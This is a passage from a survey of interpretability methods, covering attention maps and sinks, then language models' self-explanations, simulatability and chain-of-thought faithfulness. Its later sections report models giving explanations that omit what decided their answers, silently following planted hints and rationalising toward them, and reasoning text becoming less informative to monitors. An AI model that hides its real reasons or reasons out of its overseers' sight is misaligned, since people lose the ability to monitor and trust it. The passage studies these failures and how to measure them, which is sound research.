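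*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* proposed a second method, attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. The number of steps it requires grows with the square of the number of layers and the fourth power of the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, it takes on the order of $10^{15}$ steps, compared with about 30 million for rollout.

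### Attention sinks

The attention weights of a head must add up to one even if nothing in the text is useful to it. Many heads therefore put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token that receives attention from many positions regardless of its meaning. In language models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that only signals the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of Llama and other widely used models.

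Zhou and colleagues measured how the last token's attention is distributed across a prompt, averaging over all layers, heads and prompts. The first token and the last token itself together received between 63.9 per cent (OLMo-2) and 79.5 per cent (Llama-3.1) of this attention in the six models tested. In a 12-token prompt, the other ten tokens would share the remaining 20.5 per cent in Llama-3.1, averaging about 2 per cent each.

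A heat map of the raw weights would therefore show two dark tokens and little else. Leaving out these two and rescaling the rest makes the map readable, but it multiplies every other weight by almost five and hides how little attention the other tokens received. Rollout can make the problem worse. Suppose every position gives 60 per cent of its attention to the first token in every layer. Rollout halves this to 30 per cent, so the other tokens keep 70 per cent of their share at each layer. After 28 layers, they have $0.7^{28}$ of the total, or about 0.005 per cent.

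Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. Su and colleagues define a sink partly by how little information it contains. On this view, a sink's transformed vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. Some researchers remove such heads to save computation. Other researchers think the model uses the information in sinks.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. Some sinks had transformed vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these vectors to zero barely changed the model's final representations. Other sinks had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Zeroing these vectors changed the final representations substantially, but replacing them with the corresponding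 vectors from a different image had much less effect. Most of what these sinks contribute is therefore not specific to the image.

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied models that process video, sound and text. They removed single heads that gave most of their attention to the sink. Removing one with a sink score of 0.76 improved overall performance on a hallucination test by 1.36 per cent, while removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91 per cent. They also changed the sink so that it no longer attracted attention, which lowered accuracy on a video benchmark from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent in one model and from 51.7 to 37.8 per cent in another. This doesn't prove that the sink's content was useful, because the attention it lost went to other tokens, and that shift may itself have reduced accuracy.

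The two camps partly use "information" in different senses. In most language models, a token cannot receive information from later tokens, so a fixed marker at the start of every prompt always produces the same vectors. A head that attends to this marker receives a constant, which can matter a great deal, like the intercept in a regression, but contains nothing about the patient in the prompt. The amount of attention the marker gets, however, can depend on the patient.

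### Moving attention

In July 2026 Dangal and Shakya extended Jain and Wallace's question, whether different weights lead to different predictions, to models that generate text. They focused on function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, and had evidence that these words help models use earlier text. In OPT-1.3B, at 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words. Inserting commas between content words also did less damage than inserting random content words.

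One possible reason is that later positions attend to function words and pick up information there. In that case, more attention to them should help. Dangal and Shakya therefore added a bonus to their scores in every layer and head:

$$a'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d+B_j)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d+B_m)},$$

where $B_j=\delta$ if token $j$ is a function word and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=2$, the average weight on function words rose by 16 to 24 per cent, for instance from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama-3.2-1B. (This is a relative increase. Function words did not gain 16 to 24 per cent of all attention.)

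The extra attention did not significantly improve GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B it reduced the loss with distance by an average of 1.6 percentage points at 10 to 30 tokens but increased it slightly at 40 to 90 tokens, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, though that result is based on two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

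This is good evidence against using averaged weights to measure importance. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because the bonus affected all heads at once and harm in some could have hidden a benefit in a few others. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so it may not have occurred at the longer distances.

Dangal and Shakya also argue from a memory test in which models had to recall one of four invented facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 per cent of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. They say this is the opposite of what one would expect from attention. But by their own figures, attention at that distance had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and 90 per cent in Llama. The model that kept more attention therefore had better recall, so the comparison gives no reason to doubt that attention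 matters.

### Switching heads off

Researchers can also remove a head and see what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. One sets the head's output to zero, and the other replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Using the average is less likely to give later layers values they never normally receive. In an early study, Michel and colleagues tested each of BERT's 144 heads by removing it and found that most contributed little. The heads with the largest weights were not necessarily the most important.

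Zhou and colleagues instead restricted heads to attending only to the first token and the current one. A restricted head can no longer draw information from other tokens, but it still behaves much as heads often do. They applied this restriction to every head from some layer up to the last, and chose the starting layer that worked best. On prompts with a negation, Mistral's accuracy rose from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent and Llama-3.1's from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. These figures are probably somewhat inflated because the starting layer was chosen by its result. The late heads had been promoting wrong answers, such as "bird" for an animal that cannot fly. No heat map could have shown that attention in the late layers was making the answers worse, because attention weights have no sign.

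Removing a head can fail to reveal its contribution to the output. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, just as deleting one of two redundant code words did. Later parts of the network may also compensate for the loss. And removal tests the whole head, whereas a heat map is read as evidence about one token. One can test that token's role by blocking attention to it alone, although other positions may already hold a copy of its information.

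### Attention maps for generated images

Many image generators use cross-attention to connect the picture with the prompt. At each denoising step, the model computes how attention is divided among the prompt's tokens at every location in the unfinished image. The shares for a token such as "dog" across all locations form a map that can be laid over the finished picture.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these maps for the generator Stable Diffusion. Their method, DAAM, averages over $T$ denoising steps and $H$ heads:

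$$\widehat M=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}F_h\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}M_t^{(h)}\Big),$$

where $M_t^{(h)}$ contains the maps of head $h$ at step $t$ and $F_h$ enlarges them to the size of the picture. The researchers checked the maps for nouns against the outlines of the objects and asked people to rate maps for all kinds of words. They also found that the maps of descriptive adjectives spread too widely.

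Averaging hides when a word received attention and which heads were involved. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a tool that shows the attention at each step separately. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion v1.4 by how strongly each responds to animal words, and averaged only the top 30. For 100 generated animal pictures, they measured the overlap between map and animal as the area both cover divided by the area either covers. The best average overlap rose from 0.754 with DAAM to 0.777. The gain is small and depends on the number of heads, since averaging 20 heads gave at most 0.744.

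Head selection was more informative for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", which produced both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" highlighted both. The 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the rodent, and the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the computer mouse.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, use the outputs of attention instead of its weights. Their method works on Flux, a transformer that processes image patches and prompt tokens together. The user names some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the method passes a vector for each through the same layers as the prompt. The concept vectors receive information from the image, but the image receives none from them. For image outputs $o_x$ and concept outputs $o_c$, the map in each layer is

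$$\phi=\operatorname{softmax}(o_x o_c^\top),$$

and the method averages it over several layers. Like value-weighted attention, this takes account of the transformed vectors as well as the weights. The table shows the average overlap with the true outlines, in per cent.

| Method | Photographs with one main object | Photographs with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (Flux) | 71.0 | 51.4 |
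| Cross-attention weights (Flux) | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| DAAM (Stable Diffusion XL) | 64.6 | 11.0 |

### Where an object is and what put it there

All these overlap scores measure whether a map for "dog" covers the dog in the picture, not whether attention to "dog" produced it. Park and colleagues took their reference outlines from Grounded-SAM, a separate program that finds objects in finished pictures. Grounded-SAM would therefore score perfectly on their test, even though it has no access to the generator's computations.

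ConceptAttention is the clearest example of the gap between what a network represents and what causes its output. By design, its concept vectors cannot affect the picture, and the user may choose concepts that the prompt never mentioned. Helbling and colleagues also tested it on real photographs with added noise, which no prompt had produced. The maps are good evidence of what the network's vectors represent at each location, but they cannot show which word of a prompt caused which part of the picture.

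A faithful map can also fail the overlap test. The word "beach" may change a person's clothes and the light on their face, and a map that showed these effects would overlap poorly with the sand. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ELBO-T2IAlign* that cross-attention maps often misplace objects that are small, partly hidden or rare in the training data. Their correction makes the maps match the objects better, but if the network confuses two objects, the uncorrected map may be more faithful.

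*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that modifies cross-attention maps to keep a picture's layout while the text changes. Helbling and colleagues cite work in which interventions on these maps helped generators give attributes to the right objects. These results show that the maps at individual steps help control the picture, but not that DAAM's average identifies where a given word had its effect.

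To test that, one could regenerate the picture from the same starting noise with attention to "dog" reduced where the map is bright, then again with an equal reduction where it is dark. If the map shows influence correctly, the first change should alter the dog much more than the second. A weak effect would be hard to interpret, because the encoder that converts the prompt to vectors may have copied information about the dog into the vectors for other words. For the two mice, switching off the electronics heads should remove the device and leave the rodent. Park and colleagues compared the two maps but did not run that experiment.

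## The view that a model's stated reasons are evidence about its decisions

A heat map can highlight a patient's age, but it can't express a rule such as "normal readings are enough if the patient is under 50". A language model can write that sentence when asked why it answered "no". The user needs no access to the weights and can ask a follow-up question. People who treat such statements as evidence can take them as hypotheses about the model's behaviour and check them, without having to believe that the model observes its own computation.

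### Reasons written before and after the answer

A chain of thought can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. For example, the sentence "he is under 50, so the risk is low" can raise the probability of "no". Researchers can test whether it did by editing the sentence and letting the model continue. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) point out that faithfulness is a demanding requirement for a chain of thought, because each step has to influence the later steps as well as the answer.

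When a model explains its answer after giving it, the explanation can't have affected the answer, but the answer affects the explanation. If the model had sampled "yes" instead of "no", it would probably have written reasons for "yes". The explanation may still be accurate, just as a witness can accurately describe an accident without having caused it. Many current models also write a chain of thought before answering, so the explanation may summarise text that did affect the answer.

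### Prediction as the test

The main argument for stated reasons is that they can help people predict what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is accurate, a user knows that the model will refuse a question about bath bombs and answer one about grenades. An explanation's simulatability is the degree to which it lets someone correctly predict the model's outputs.

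Early studies measured simulatability with human volunteers, which is hard to do on a large scale, so many recent ones use another language model as the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual two-step procedure:

$$\hat y_{\text{cf}}^{(1)}=P(x,y,x_{\text{cf}}),\qquad \hat y_{\text{cf}}^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x_{\text{cf}}).$$

The predictor $P$ sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a counterfactual input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and guesses the model's answer to the counterfactual. It then guesses again after also seeing the explanation $e$. The first guess serves as a baseline, because the original answer alone may make the counterfactual answer easy to predict.

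Mayne and colleagues turned the difference into a score, the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 78 per cent of the time with them, the gain is $0.08/0.30\approx0.27$, which means the explanations reduced wrong predictions by about 27 per cent. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that predictors did better without them.

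Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models served as predictors. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of yes-or-no style questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They generated the car dilemmas with a program. For the other six datasets, they paired existing records that differed in at most two features. Earlier methods often changed one feature at a time and could produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

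Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions overall. The gain was 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and between 27 and 35 per cent for the eight commercial models. It varied more by subject, from 42.8 per cent for diabetes to 6.0 per cent for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4 per cent.

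Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases without the explanation and in 12 to 20 per cent with it. A sensible list of reasons might reduce this error even if it did not come from the model.

### Explanations that mislead

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations left all five predictors wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little too strong because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too.

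In one of the dilemmas, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve. Under the stated principle they should have continued in both versions, but a preference for sparing women would explain both choices. Each model answered each version only once, so showing that sex decided the choice would require repeated runs.

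In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation named her occupation as the dominant factor and mentioned neither race nor marital status. But it predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record. Because both features changed together, the pair doesn't show whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction.

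Despite such cases, Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models hide their use of sensitive characteristics. Misleading explanations of income predictions were about equally common whether or not the counterfactual changed race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that most failures occur because relevant considerations are hard to put into words.

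### Whether models know themselves

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model wrote the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
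|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having joined less than three years earlier, and Sonnet's focused on her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the counterfactual when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

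The researchers interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge, meaning that models have information about themselves that outside observers lack. One possible source is the model's own chain of thought, which it could read and the other model couldn't. But the Gemma models, which don't write one, also had an advantage, though the smallest.

There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. The other models' explanations produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of the gain required no self-knowledge. Those models were explaining their own answers and had not been asked to study the target model. An observer who had seen a hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might also have noticed how much weight it gave to time in the job. The experiment shows that explanations contain information specific to the model, but not that an outside observer couldn't obtain it.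 A model could even provide this information without observing its computation, by stating a general belief about why employees leave and applying the same belief to the next employee.

Other evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage; a stronger Qwen model could explain a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'.

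### Which claims the gain supports

A positive gain is direct evidence for prediction claims, at least on average and for inputs like those in the test. Mayne and colleagues used short records with two possible answers, and the gain fell as the paired records became less similar. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the two-step test with people as well as models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, found no benefit from ordinary explanations for any of five predictors. Explanations that help predict a model's answers about patient records may therefore not help predict its unusual answers in long conversations.

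A gain of zero doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the predictor may have ignored it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as predictors can bypass explanations. The paper also describes simulatability as a measure of usefulness rather than internal faithfulness, whereas Mayne and colleagues call a gain of 1 "perfectly faithful".

The difference matters most for process claims, since even perfect prediction wouldn't show whether the heart disease model compares age with a threshold or adds up risk points. Mayne and colleagues' results show that text can help prediction without being the text most likely to have affected the answer. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user improved prediction more than the chains of thought that preceded them, perhaps because the chains were over five times as long and harder to use.

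For an influence claim, a stated reason is mainly useful for suggesting what to change. GPT-5.2's explanation cited the employee's time in the job, but only a run that changes that detail alone can show its effect. Stated reasons give little support to absence claims, as the omission of race and marital status shows. Researchers have planted hints in prompts to test for omissions directly. Stated reasons do not support guarantees, because the gain is an average, and Mayne and colleagues say that it may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

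### Answers that vary between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that common faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because outputs vary between runs. A mismatch in a single run may therefore be due to chance. If a model answers "yes" to each counterfactual 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect explanation can't raise a predictor's accuracy above 80 per cent. If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation, the highest possible gain is $0.10/0.30\approx0.33$.

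Researchers can measure this limit by repeating runs. Mayne and colleagues found that the highest possible gain was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall and a seventh of Gemma's, which justifies running tests many times but not abandoning them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that edited prompts may trigger refusals or contain artificial patterns that models can exploit. Using existing records, as Mayne and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

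They propose also asking what people can do with an explanation. They see this as a complement to faithfulness, because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. For instance, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. Researchers would then measure whether doctors decide more accurately or quickly, and how often they wrongly override a good judgement. Researchers should also count the errors that explanations cause, since Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

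Faithfulness may matter less for this use than they suggest. A doctor can check an argument about an ECG against the ECG, however the model produced it. But a patient who wants to know why the model answered "no" needs an explanation of what the model did, and a good medical argument doesn't provide that.

### Training models to explain themselves

If stated reasons are often unfaithful, developers could train models to give better ones, but nobody has true explanations to train on. Doi and colleagues made approximate explanations for two models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. They used leave-one-out to find the word with the largest effect on the model's answer, and trained the model to name that word. They also trained versions that blanked out that word or replaced it to reverse the answer.

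An explanation passed the test if making the change it indicated altered the model's answer. The table shows the share of the 13B model's explanations that passed before and after training.

| Form of explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Inference between sentences | Topic of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Blank out the word | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
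| Reverse the answer | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Training improved seven of the nine scores. Training on the tasks' correct answers instead mostly had little effect or lowered the scores. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After learning to name decisive words in tweets, the model scored 0.072 higher on inference and 0.044 higher on news.

The scores are low partly because of the test, since often no single word is enough to change an answer. Even the training examples for tweets, which named the most influential word, passed only 30 per cent of the time. It is also unclear whether the model learned anything about itself. It may have learned only which words usually matter, such as "hate" in a tweet or "Iraq" in a headline, and another model could learn that too.

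In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) computed one attribution for a model's answer and another for its explanation, then measured how closely the two agreed in ranking the prompt's words. They sampled five explanations for each question and trained the model to prefer the best-matching one over the worst. On a set of common-sense questions, this raised the average rank correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.182 to 0.206, with hardly any change in accuracy. Training the model to imitate the best explanations instead lowered the correlation to 0.107.

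The improvement was small and mostly limited to the attribution method used in training. When Admoni and colleagues compared LIME with a version of integrated gradients, the two methods chose the same best explanation only about 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected from picking one of five at random. The measure also does not account for the explanation's meaning. A model that relied on a patient's age and then wrote "his age made no difference" could score well, because both the answer and the false sentence depend on the age in the prompt.

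Another option is to reward explanations for helping a predictor, as *Self-CTRL* proposes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar idea to chains of thought and warns the predictor not to assume that the model will answer correctly. The choice of predictor matters. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, and many of those claims were wrong.

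## Whether stated reasons include what decided the answer

Mayne and colleagues compared pairs of existing records, so they had to infer what a stated reason left out. A hint experiment avoids this by putting a known influence into the prompt. If that influence changes the answer, a researcher can check whether the model's reasoning text mentions it.

### The hint experiment

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

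1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run mentions the cue.

The result is the share of cases in which the chain mentions the cue, counting only cases where the cue affected the answer. When the cue had no effect, a chain that leaves it out omits no reason for the answer.

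*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. In their chains of thought, the models gave other reasons and never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, would mention hints they had used. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

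Newer models often score higher. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions containing the same kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen's figure for the same model, so comparing the two studies gives only weak evidence of progress. The trend isn't uniform either. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was substantially less informative to monitors than that of earlier models.

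The acknowledgement rate can also depend on whether the hint points to the right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Most hint experiments, including Young's, use hints that point to wrong answers, so their results may be poor evidence of how often models silently use correct ones.

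As with the two heart patients, a single run of each prompt is weak evidence that the change in the prompt changed the answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) samples 200 to 500 runs per question with each hint and without any. Suppose a model chooses C in 10 per cent of runs without the hint and 60 per cent with it. If the hint only moves answers towards C, one in six of the hinted runs that end in C would have ended in C without it. In those runs, a chain of thought that omits the hint may be faithful.

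### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on what counts as a mention. A model might write "the professor suggests C" in its chain of thought and then derive C from the chemistry, as though the suggestion had made no difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three graders to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Thirty-eight search patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases the patterns missed raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, accepted 69.7 per cent.

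| Kind of hint | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion to agree with | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer to stay consistent with | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Details of how the answer is graded | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The graders disagreed about 885 cases involving opinions, and Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter in 883 of them. So the models nearly always mentioned the opinion, but often without presenting it as a reason. The choice of grader also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

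The appropriate standard depends on what someone wants to know. A mention is enough for an auditor checking whether a prompt contained a suspicious cue. But a user who wants to know why the model chose C needs the stricter standard, because "the professor suggests C, and the chemistry confirms it" is misleading if the model would have answered B without the professor.

Graders also make mistakes in applying their own standard. Zaman and Srivastava's grader, a language model, agreed with their manual labels 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of all the chains that mentioned it. When most chains don't mention the hint, a grader can agree with manual labels often and still detect mentions poorly.

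It also matters whether the grader reads the chain or the shorter answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of cases the chain referred to the hint and the answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. Users who see only the answer would miss most of the references. Training may simply have taught the models to argue for a conclusion in the answer rather than recount how they reached it, in which case they would not be withholding something they know, as the title suggests they are.

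### Changing the written steps

Hint experiments test whether a chain of thought leaves something out. Researchers can also edit the chain to see whether its steps affect the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues truncated chains from Claude models, inserted mistakes and reworded steps, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

In an example given by Barez and colleagues, a model's chain of thought for the square root of 144 included the step "144 = 12 × 12". When researchers deleted the step, the model still answered 12. The model therefore didn't need the step to reach its answer, but it may still have used the step when it was there. It could have relied on a memorised answer only after the step was deleted.

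A changed answer is ambiguous too, because an odd edit to the chain of thought may itself disrupt the output. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by predicting the new answer before making the edit. Suppose a chain of thought calculates the perimeter of a right-angled triangle as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, and a researcher changes the 13 to 16. If the model now answers 33, it used the written number. If it answers 30, it ignored or corrected the number. If it answers 47, the edit probably just disrupted the output.

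Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, built this kind of prediction into arithmetic tasks. A program recalculates what the answer should be after each edit, and the model passes only if it gives that answer. They used the tasks to study another choice that affects measured rates, which is whether to include cases where the model originally answered incorrectly. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit, and let $C$ be 1 if the original answer was correct. Keeping only the correct cases changes the measured rate by

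$$\Delta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

Suppose 80 of 100 original answers are correct, and the edit works as it should in 64 of these and in 6 of the other 20. The edit's success rate is then 70 per cent across all cases and 80 per cent where the original answer was correct. For GLM-5.3, the actual difference between these two rates was 7.4 percentage points. Harder problems explain part of this difference, since variation in the number of operations accounted for 43 per cent of it.

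Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers and found several incompatible ways of choosing cases. Some tests keep only the cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. This makes sense for comparing the two routes to an answer, but it excludes the cases where the chain changed the answer, which is where it most clearly mattered.

Researchers can also insert new text into a chain. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and measured how often a particular item appeared in the final list of answers over 100 runs per query. When the inserted text gave a plausible reason against the item, the share of runs that listed it fell by a median of 60 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for the larger Qwen model. The result shows that text in these models' chains can change their answers, but not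 how much the models rely on text they have written themselves.

### The case against chains of thought as explanations

Barez and colleagues first published their argument in 2025, and the 2026 version responds to some of the criticism. They hold that a chain of thought is a faithful explanation only if it meets four conditions:

- *Causal relevance.* Every written step makes a difference. If the model reaches the same conclusion after someone replaces a step with its negation, the step is irrelevant.
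- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on something else. Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into an otherwise correct derivation without mentioning that line. The derivation isn't what led to the answer.
- *Completeness.* The text includes all the critical causes, though not every internal operation.
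- *Soundness.* The steps follow the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law.

The last condition is hard to defend as part of faithfulness. If a model reasons badly, a faithful account of its reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the condition from being strict, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The argument holds just as well with only the first three.

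They then describe three ways in which chains fail, and what a reader may still conclude in each case.

| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What the chain is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | The model follows a hint and invents a derivation that leads to it | Add or remove the hint and compare the answers | Nothing as an account of the decision, because it describes a different process |
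| Silent error correction | The chain gives a hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct 13 | Read the steps for contradictions | Partly useful, because the answer is right even though the written route is wrong |
| Latent shortcut | The model uses a memorised pattern that the chain leaves out | Examine the model's activations | Useful after validation, because the chain is incomplete rather than false |

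In an example of the first failure, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The third failure is the least serious by this account. It occurs, for example, when a model adds two numbers partly by a kind of lookup but describes only the method taught in school. The table is of limited help to someone with a single chain of reasoning, because a rationalisation and an honest derivation can look identical. Only someone who already knows that the answer is right can be reassured by the second row.

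Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chains of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain being a faithful account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent for medicine (14 of 35 papers), 38 per cent for autonomous robots (14 of 37) and 23 per cent for law and finance (3 of 13). The last figure could easily be due to chance, and a different classifier might have classified the papers differently, as Young's results show for hints. The count is still good evidence that researchers commonly make this assumption, though it doesn't measure how often the chains in those papers were unfaithful.

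Barez and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that a transformer can compute several routes to an answer in parallel, while a chain of thought has to present steps one at a time. They want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but to test any chain they present as an explanation and report the result.

### Steps that carry a computation without describing it

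Written steps can be necessary for an answer and still explain very little. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board will contain what the person needs to continue, but these notes may leave out most of the calculations and may be in a private shorthand.

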